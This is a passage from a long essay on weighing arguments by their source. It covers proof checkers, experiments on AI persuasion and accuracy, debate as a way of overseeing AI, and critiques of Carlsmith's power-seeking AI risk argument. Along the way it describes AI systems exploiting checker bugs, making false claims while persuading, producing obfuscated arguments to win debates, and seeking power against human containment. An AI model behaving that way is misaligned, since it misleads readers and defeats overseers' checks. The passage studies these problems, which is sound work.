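The origin of a proof can matter again here. A file may pass because the proof is valid or because its author found a bug in the checker, so passing is a collider, like a speech that may convince because it is true or because the speaker is skilled. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove something false, though he saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an AI agent try this without being asked.

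The remedy is to use more checkers, preferably ones that don't share bugs. Lean's kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions, and Breitner counts 36 in a public collection. Volunteers checked the Riemann proof with several of them, written by different people in different programming languages. These could still all accept the same false theorem if Lean's logic itself were faulty. Two of the checkers, including one that Breitner wrote, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

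### Arguments about the world

Ord and colleagues say that a scientific argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. A formal check covers only the calculations, so it wouldn't have caught Lord Kelvin's mistake about the Earth's age. If an argument's theory is 95% likely to be adequate, its model 90% likely to be adequate, and its calculations 98% likely to be correct, the argument has a 16% chance of containing a flaw. Certifying the calculations lowers this only to 14.5%.

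Contested concepts cause a different problem. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its drug is safe because nobody in a six-month trial suffered serious harm, and that doctors may prescribe safe drugs for life. Before Lean can check the argument, somebody has to decide whether "safe" means the same thing both times. If they use one symbol for both, Lean accepts the argument without showing that the meaning may have changed. If they use two, Lean rejects the argument until somebody adds a premise that drugs which are safe for six months are safe for life. No rule of logic determines which translation is faithful.

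Even so, formalising an argument like this one could be worth the effort, because someone would have to state the missing premise. The command that lists a theorem's axioms would also list the premises about the drug. If the conclusion follows from the premises, its probability is at least 100% minus the sum of their probabilities of being false. For example, if five premises are each 95% likely, the conclusion is at least 75% likely, whether or not the premises are independent.

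Software can also show that premises contradict each other. Kurt Gödel left a formal argument for the existence of God, and in 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo ran it through automated provers. The conclusion followed from Dana Scott's revised version of the axioms, but the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript turned out to be inconsistent, so any statement would follow from them. Believers and atheists can both accept these results and still disagree about whether Scott's axioms are true.

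If the manufacturer's argument had a formal proof, a reader could ignore who drew the inference. But the company also ran the trial, decided how long it should last and chose which results to publish. The reader would still need to consider that when deciding how far to believe the premises.

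## Arguments written by AI systems that are good at persuading

Most of what people read from AI systems is ordinary prose, which no proof checker can verify. Some of it comes from systems that people have trained or instructed to change readers' minds. These systems may resemble the skilled speaker discussed earlier, who was so persuasive that convincing people was only weak evidence that she was right. Researchers have measured how persuasive AI systems are, and some of their results also show how much the persuasion depends on the truth.

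### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Training and instructions made the most difference. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%. In the more successful method, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Telling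 a model to use facts and evidence worked 27% better than telling it to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). By comparison, using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and tailoring the argument to the listener never added more than one.

The instruction to use facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
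|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. At those rates, a listener would hear about 15 true claims and 10 false ones, whereas under the other instructions they might hear 8 true and 2 false.

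The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

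The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Checking them at five minutes each would take about three hours, but a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Listeners also couldn't sense when something was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the other side had "lied or made things up". Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

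An earlier study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that personal information makes AI much more persuasive. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have it. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

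But the researchers later found a mistake in their comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal information. According to their *Author Correction* (2026), the difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). So the study shows that GPT-4 with personal information out-argued ordinary people, but not that the information was the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments suggest that such information helps only a little.

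### True conclusions and false ones

Persuasive AI would be less worrying if it persuaded people mainly of true conclusions. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether a model could also increase belief in them.

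Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. Another experiment, with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, gave similar results. In both experiments, participants thought the arguments for the conspiracy theories were stronger.

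Very large changes of mind were a better guide to the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. If we treat the case against as true, which it nearly always was, a change that large was about 2.3 times as likely when the model was right as when it was wrong. An undecided reader who notices that an AI has moved them that far could then be 70% sure that it was right. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and it may be specific to conspiracy theories.

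Telling the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect to 4.6 points when it promoted a theory, but the model could still lower belief by 11 points when it argued against one. Sometimes it stopped promoting the theory and argued against it instead. But true statements can also mislead. Among the conversations promoting a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, as Yudkowsky's hired arguer did.

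### What a label tells the reader

The European Union now requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. If readers used an argument's origin as evidence, we might expect such a label to change how much the argument persuades them.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the message as the work of an expert AI model for some participants and of a human policy expert for others, and left it unlabeled for the rest. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was or how accurate people thought it was.

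These readers may not have judged the messages purely on their merits. They may have thought that an expert AI and a human expert were about equally reliable, and so had no reason to treat their messages differently. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors by hand, so a reader who discounted the AI's message would have been discounting a fairly good one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated who wrote an argument from what the author was trying to do. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was promoting a policy:

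| What people learned beforehand | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| The chatbot is an AI | 13.1 points |
| It is an AI, and here are its instructions to persuade you and hide that goal | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone realised that they were talking to an AI, with or without the label, so the label gave them no new information. The instructions did, and people who saw them argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative. The researchers disclosed the goal, the method and the secrecy together, so we can't tell which of the three mattered most. We also can't tell whether people were right to be persuaded only half as much, because policy questions have no agreed set of correct answers.

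Warnings about a system's character may have less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom were told that a chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The warning made them see the chatbot as less objective but barely changed how much they followed its advice. One possible reason is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure told people which position the chatbot would argue for, and it is hard to correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

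### Debate in front of a weaker judge

A reader who can't check every claim in an argument could ask a second AI to look for the bad ones. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which one won. Courts use opposing advocates for the same reason, but an AI debate can also keep narrowing the dispute until it reaches a question the judge can settle.

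Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent objects to a step that relies on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the program uses, and a human can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

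If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, 20 rounds can narrow a million steps to one. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly answer any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. (In complexity theory terms, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.) The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

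The first experiments with language models gave debaters an advantage they often wouldn't have in practice. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. We would expect a single persuasive speaker to have the opposite effect. Skill at persuasion is less dangerous when the other side has it too, provided that the truth is easier to defend. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no private information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

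*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions about unfamiliar science and technology, with no text hidden from the judges. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser defended one of the two statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

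The improvement from debate is encouraging, but the judges started below 50%, so random guessing would also have improved their accuracy. They went from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92, and guessing would produce 53 or more about 9% of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been chance.

Debate can at best bring out what the debaters know. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer could argue for it as well as an opponent argues for the right one. Oversight also gets harder as the gap between judge and debaters widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four ways for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four did worse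 as the stronger system improved.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Irving's proposal relies on the honest debater being able to identify the bad step. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the idea with human debaters on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could identify the faulty step. In *Debate update*, they call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

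They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that such a number has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose neither debater can find the factors:

1. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, and divides all the possible factors into a million ranges.
2. She claims that there is no factor in the first range, none in the second, and so on.
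3. At most two of these million claims are false, since the number has only two prime factors.
4. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but has no idea which, so he picks a range at random.
5. The judge checks that range and almost certainly finds no factor.

In terms of the earlier formula, this check has a detection rate of at most two in a million, so passing it is hardly any evidence that the argument is sound. This argument looks suspicious because the honest debater's search is obviously impossible. Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step. When Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of two honest arguments, each already had about 30 steps.

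The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. In the strategy Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend, picks a related claim that would have an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong, argues for that claim, and then repeats the process.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or so robust that it would take many flaws to make it fail. Suppose an argument is robust enough that it can reach a false conclusion only if at least 30% of its steps are wrong. Checking ten steps at random would then expose a false conclusion about 97% of the time, even if the argument had a million steps.

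*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the result of a full examination. They are also a problem for anyone who reads a long AI-written argument. A system rewarded for convincing people may learn to produce them without anyone intending it, because an argument with no visible flaw earns rewards whether or not its conclusion is true.

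### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by no longer requiring the honest debater to find the flaw. In their version, a prover called Alice defends an answer and an estimator called Bob puts probabilities on what she says:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice divides her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
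3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She divides that subclaim into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach something a human can judge.
5. Alice gains points when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she said, and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick a subclaim to attack, so he would pick a true one nine times in ten and lose. Now he can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that Alice's answer is almost certainly wrong. These estimates are consistent because he is sure one of the ten is false.

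To win points, Alice has to show that 90% is the wrong figure for some subclaim. If she picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, and a human judges it, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. She would do better only if she knew which subclaims were true, and then the flaw wouldn't be hidden from her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice, on average over the questions, with only moderately more computing power than she has. The bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim Alice makes per round, so the extra power is guaranteed to be moderate only if the number of subclaims stays small.

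An honest Alice needs two further assumptions to be sure of winning. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument correctly. The argument must also be *stable*, so that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Stability is measured by a number ρ, such that if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε.

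For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Then ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. If a conclusion depends on all ten steps of a chain, ρ is 10 and the doubt could reach 10%. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected it.)

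If either assumption fails, Alice may lose even when she is right, because the judge can't distinguish her fragile but correct argument from an obfuscated one. Failing this way is sensible if accepting a false argument would be worse than rejecting a true one. But Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to verify. Prover-estimator debate would reject arguments for those decisions, and we wouldn't learn whether they were right.

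The theorem also assumes that the human judges the last step correctly and that training makes both systems play well. Its guarantee holds only on average, so Alice could still win with a false answer to one important question.

### Whether a system's purpose matters after a check

Some people will say that an argument written by AI deserves the same check as any other. The category "AI" is too broad to be much use as evidence of whether an argument is accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. If Lean has verified a proof of the right statement, the aims of the proof's author don't matter.

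The opposite reply is that readers need to know what a system's developers trained it to do. The method of choosing among 12 drafts shows why. Suppose a single draft would convince you 30% of the time if its conclusion were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Suppose also that the drafts succeed or fail independently, and that the system always sends you a convincing one if it has one. If you start out undecided:

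| What the system sends | Convinces you if true | Convinces you if false | Your confidence once convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only draft | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| The most convincing of 12 drafts | 99% | 72% | 58% |

You should be less confident in the second case, even if the words are exactly the same in both. Rereading them more carefully won't tell you how many drafts the system threw away. You would need either a better check or information about how the system chose the words.

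A system's willingness to argue for false conclusions matters too. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked four models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97% of the time. GPT-5.2 complied 21.4% of the time, and in 62.5% of cases it argued against the theory instead. Suppose clients ask each model for 100 arguments on the true side of some question and 100 on the false side, and it always agrees to write the ones for the true side. An argument from Claude Opus 4.6 would then be about 51% likely to be on the true side before anyone had read it. GPT-5.2 would write about 21 arguments for the false side and 162 for the true side, including 62 where the client had asked for the opposite, so an argument from it would be about 88% likely to be on the true side. Newer models have replaced both, but the example shows how much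 the usefulness of an AI label can depend on which model it names.

I think the second reply is right about casual reading, and about any check that tests only whether individual claims are true. It goes too far in calling the training objective indispensable. An objective is a rough guide to what a system will do. Developers may describe it inaccurately, and a system can learn something they didn't intend. Systems that nobody trained specifically for persuasion may also have learned to persuade. Barnes and Christiano warn that when trainers don't know the right answer, they are likely to reward whatever sounds plausible to them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) found that five language models used persuasive techniques in virtually all of the everyday conversations it examined, without anyone asking them to.

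The system's objective matters because it affects how often readers fail to catch its false arguments. If we could measure that rate directly, for the same kind of question and the same kind of check, we would no longer need to consider the objective when deciding how much to trust an argument.

### What to measure

To decide between the two replies, researchers could train copies of one model for different purposes, such as being accurate and being persuasive. They would ask each copy to argue for true and false claims that have known answers but are unfamiliar to the readers. Readers would then check the arguments in one of two ways, by reading them once or by taking an hour with search tools and an opposing AI. With invented results for 100 true and 100 false claims per row:

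| Copy's purpose | Reader's check | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One reading | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Persuasion | One reading | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| Accuracy | An hour with tools | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Persuasion | An hour with tools | 90 | 5 | 95% |

If the results looked like this, someone who had read an argument once would need to know the copy's purpose, but someone who had spent an hour on the argument could almost ignore the purpose. If a large gap remained after an hour, the purpose would still matter after the best check most people could manage.

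The researchers could also tell half the readers which copy wrote each argument and compare the accuracy of the two groups' final probabilities. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed that people become harder to persuade when they learn a chatbot's purpose. This experiment would show whether people also become better at telling which of its arguments to believe.

The results would apply most directly to questions like the ones in the test. Extending them to questions nobody can yet answer would be risky, especially if a system had a stake in the outcome. For example, a system might argue honestly about supersonic aircraft but less honestly about whether people should trust it.

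## Applying the positions to the argument that AI could end humanity

Nobody can look up whether AI could end humanity, so readers have to judge the claim from arguments. Many of those arguments come from people with strong views about what the future should look like, so critics have paid a lot of attention to who these people are.

### What Gebru and Torres infer from the history

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself far beyond human intelligence, and cosmists also want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think better. Effective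 altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future.

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and traces it to twentieth-century eugenicists. Early eugenicists mainly tried to control who had children, but some also imagined going beyond the human species. Modern transhumanists took up this aim in the late 1980s and hoped to achieve it with genetic engineering and other new technologies. Gebru says the link to AI was more direct than she expected. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote an early book on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), also wrote a cosmist manifesto. She says he wants AGI in order to create post-humans.

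Gebru and Torres draw conclusions from this history mostly about motives and harms. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, with tens of billions of dollars from wealthy sympathisers. In a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that they also find old prejudices in the movement today, such as a preoccupation with IQ. They blame the race for systems that harm marginalised groups and use up resources, and argue that companies can talk about human extinction to avoid answering for harm they are already doing.

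All of this could be true whether or not AI could end humanity. A company might warn about extinction to draw attention away from how it treats its workers, and the warning might still be right.

By the test for appeals to origin, the eugenic ancestry counts against the argument only if we would be more likely to find it when the argument is wrong than when it is right. That seems doubtful, because people fascinated by superhuman minds would probably be among the first to worry about them, whether or not the danger was real. Torres also says that the movement has two camps, "accelerationists" and "doomers", which differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. DAIR's page cites Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. If the same ancestry produced both high and low estimates of the danger, it is hardly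 evidence that the high ones are wrong.

Gebru and Torres's best argument about AGI doesn't rely on the history of AGI. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. Nobody can list everything a system meant for every task should and shouldn't do, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design adequate tests for one. If they are right, their argument supports the people they criticise, because a system nobody can test properly is harder to control.

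Brennan replies that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might drive us extinct within 30 years. Gebru recalls hearing, more than ten years ago, that preventing a murderous superintelligence should come before everything else, even if the chance of one is minuscule, because so many future lives are at stake. Brennan answers that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Most people who worry about advanced AI expect it long before 2100, and many of them aren't transhumanists.

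Brennan is right that we can't learn from the history how dangerous AI is. But Brennan also argues from origin, by tracing Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres's opinion of economic growth has no bearing on whether AI companies exploit workers, just as Goertzel's manifesto has none on whether AI is dangerous.

### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument so that readers can assess each part. He wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion, and that also make and carry out plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system could have a reason to seek it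 even if nobody intended that. Unlike a damaged nuclear plant, the system might also try to stop people from containing the harm it causes.

Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Who or what could check it |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Tests of new systems as they appear |
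| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Anyone who looks at what companies are building and selling |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Specialists and, in part, experiments |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Experiments on small-scale versions, then events |
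| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Nothing directly in advance |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Anyone, by thinking about what they value |

An existential catastrophe, roughly, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. People could survive one. The six probabilities multiply to about 5%:

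0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He considers all these numbers tentative. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high figures for every premise, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

A lay reader can confirm in a minute that the catastrophe follows if all six premises are true. Who drew that inference then no longer matters, on Yudkowsky's view of authority. The reader can also judge the incentives and the final value judgment reasonably well without Carlsmith's help. But a lay reader who finds nothing wrong with the 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems has learned very little, because they would probably have found nothing wrong with 10% or 80% either.

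Assessing Carlsmith's reasons for that 40% takes specialist knowledge. Developers choose systems that do well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't directly control or understand the goals that result. On the other hand, strong training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and companies have reasons not to release systems they distrust. How well such training works is a technical question, so at this point in the argument a lay reader has most reason to care about Carlsmith's record and contacts.

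The first two premises need much less judgment than they did in 2021. AI systems have since out-persuaded champion debaters and proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and companies are competing to build systems that can plan and act on their own. If we treat both premises as certain and keep the other figures, the product rises from 5% to about 10%. This isn't a proper update, because the other figures should change too. Carlsmith settled on 40% partly because he thought 50 years was a long time in which to make progress on safety.

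### Whether multiplying stages gives too low an answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses this example to illustrate what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which splitting an event into many stages makes it look less likely than it is. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar objection to Carlsmith's estimate.

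Carlsmith had written in his report that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the final probability. If six premises are each 97% likely, given the ones before, the probability that all six are true is about 83%. Someone who never goes above 85% would give each premise 85% and get about 38%.

People may also estimate the later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world handles AI carelessly. In a careless world, two failures each have an 80% chance, and in a careful world each has a 20% chance. Each failure is then 50% likely overall, and multiplying those two figures gives a 25% chance of both. The right answer is 34%, because the first failure is a sign that we are in the careless world, which makes the second more likely.

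Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Using fewer stages can also mislead, because a single broad question can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference, since he was trying to keep his figures consistent and was used to thinking in six stages.

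The forecaster Nuño Sempere objects to how people around him used Soares's criticism. When a breakdown into stages gives a low probability, the method may be biased, or the event may be unlikely because many things would have to go wrong. He thinks both explanations deserve some probability, and that his friends had accepted only the first. Researchers could estimate the size of the bias by asking people to forecast many events both in stages and directly, then scoring the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Silver's mistake can't provide that estimate, because it is a single case that Yudkowsky chose because it went wrong.

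### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the usual case for existential risk on grounds that don't depend on anyone's record. They argue that it relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that AI will surpass us and escape our control seems to need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The claim that a very intelligent system could have any goal, however foolish, needs only skill at achieving whatever goal it has. A system with general intelligence might reconsider a foolish goal, and one with only the narrower skill might not escape our control.

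This is the same sort of mistake as using "safe" in two senses in the drug manufacturer's argument, and a lay reader can check for it by replacing the word with one definition throughout. Carlsmith's version holds up fairly well. He uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning and communicating. He says his argument depends very little on the term, and his premises describe abilities instead.

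Goals matter again in his last premise, because losing power to AI would be less of a catastrophe if highly intelligent systems tended to develop good aims. Carlsmith doubts they would do so just because those aims are right. If you program a system to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it won't decide that it ought to win. The example makes it plausible that a system can be highly skilled without having good aims, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in systems that learn from human writing. Carlsmith accepts that other reasons for expecting similar aims are harder to assess.

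### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

By 2022 Yudkowsky had come to think that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give this opinion more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He supported this with examples of dramatic predictions:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010, and thought it would destroy humanity by default.
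- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough. AI progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel's other examples depend more on whether one accepts particular criticisms of Yudkowsky's arguments. He calls the whole list cherry-picked and says a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. This makes it hard to calculate a flaw rate from the list, since six bad forecasts would be a terrible record out of eight but might be a good one out of forty.

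One critic replied that anyone who makes big claims in a new field will get some wrong, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided making such claims. The critic added that over ten years many effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel answered that we shouldn't necessarily adopt an original thinker's probabilities, because the first person to take a theory seriously may be too attached to it to judge it well. He later accepted that he hadn't shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience.

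The same critic thought exact probabilities seldom affect decisions, because knowing which ideas to take seriously is more important. Another commenter disagreed, giving pandemic prevention as an example. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic matters only in the remaining one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value.

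Garfinkel's criticism applies to people who defer to Yudkowsky. It applies much less to Carlsmith's premises, which don't require a sudden breakthrough in a basement. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, close to Carlsmith's original 5%. He also thought it plausible that this risk deserves more attention than any other existential risk. So a reader could stop deferring to Yudkowsky and still think the danger is very serious.

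### Who makes the arguments and who checks them

One of Sempere's two broader worries is about long chains of reasoning with fuzzy concepts. He compares them to the case for a tax on land. Many people are persuaded that taxing the value of land wouldn't distort anyone's decisions, because the supply of land is fixed. But somebody has to measure what the land would be worth without buildings and other improvements, and that may introduce inefficiency. Similarly, many early arguments about AI described systems quite unlike today's. An argument that holds for an arbitrarily intelligent machine may have little bearing on the next system that gets built.

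He also worries about who looks for arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for danger, while people who find it silly usually work on something else. Suppose there are 20 good considerations on each side, and each multiplies the odds by 1.2 in its side's favour. An undecided reader who sees all 40 should stay at 50%. If one side has found 18 of its 20 and the other only 4, the reader will reach 93%, even though every published consideration is real and nobody has hidden anything.

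Newcomers also tend to have different objections, so an experienced advocate can answer them one person at a time, and nobody has to face them all together. This resembles the situation in which Alexander would set an argument aside, although he would also want to know whether the reader finds the sceptics' arguments just as convincing.

Sempere calls his piece partly a reaction to views that perhaps nobody holds any more, and he still put the risk at about 10%. A commenter whose estimate was nearer 5% thought people with estimates like that had often allowed for these biases already. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most are "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he tried, hazily, to adjust his figures for this. The imbalance has probably also shrunk, because AI companies and their investors now have a large financial interest in good rebuttals.

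The philosopher David Thorstad criticises how effective altruists publish and fund research. Their foundations have spent heavily on institutes and prizes, which can make a topic seem more important to scholars than it otherwise would. Funders may also unintentionally favour work that agrees with them. Much of the writing appears in blog posts, forum discussions and foundation reports. When these have reviewers, the reviewers often share the movement's outlook and can't reject the work. Thorstad also thinks that a few celebrities, including Yudkowsky, get more deference than they have earned.

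The lack of ordinary peer review for Carlsmith's report may matter less than it seems. The BMJ's reviewers caught 29% of planted errors, and at that rate passing review multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by only about 1.4. The shared outlook of the report's own reviewers, who included Garfinkel, Soares and Yudkowsky, is a bigger problem, because they are likely to miss the same flaws as Carlsmith. These three disagree about the size of the risk, which helps, but they all take it seriously.

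### How the forecasters have done

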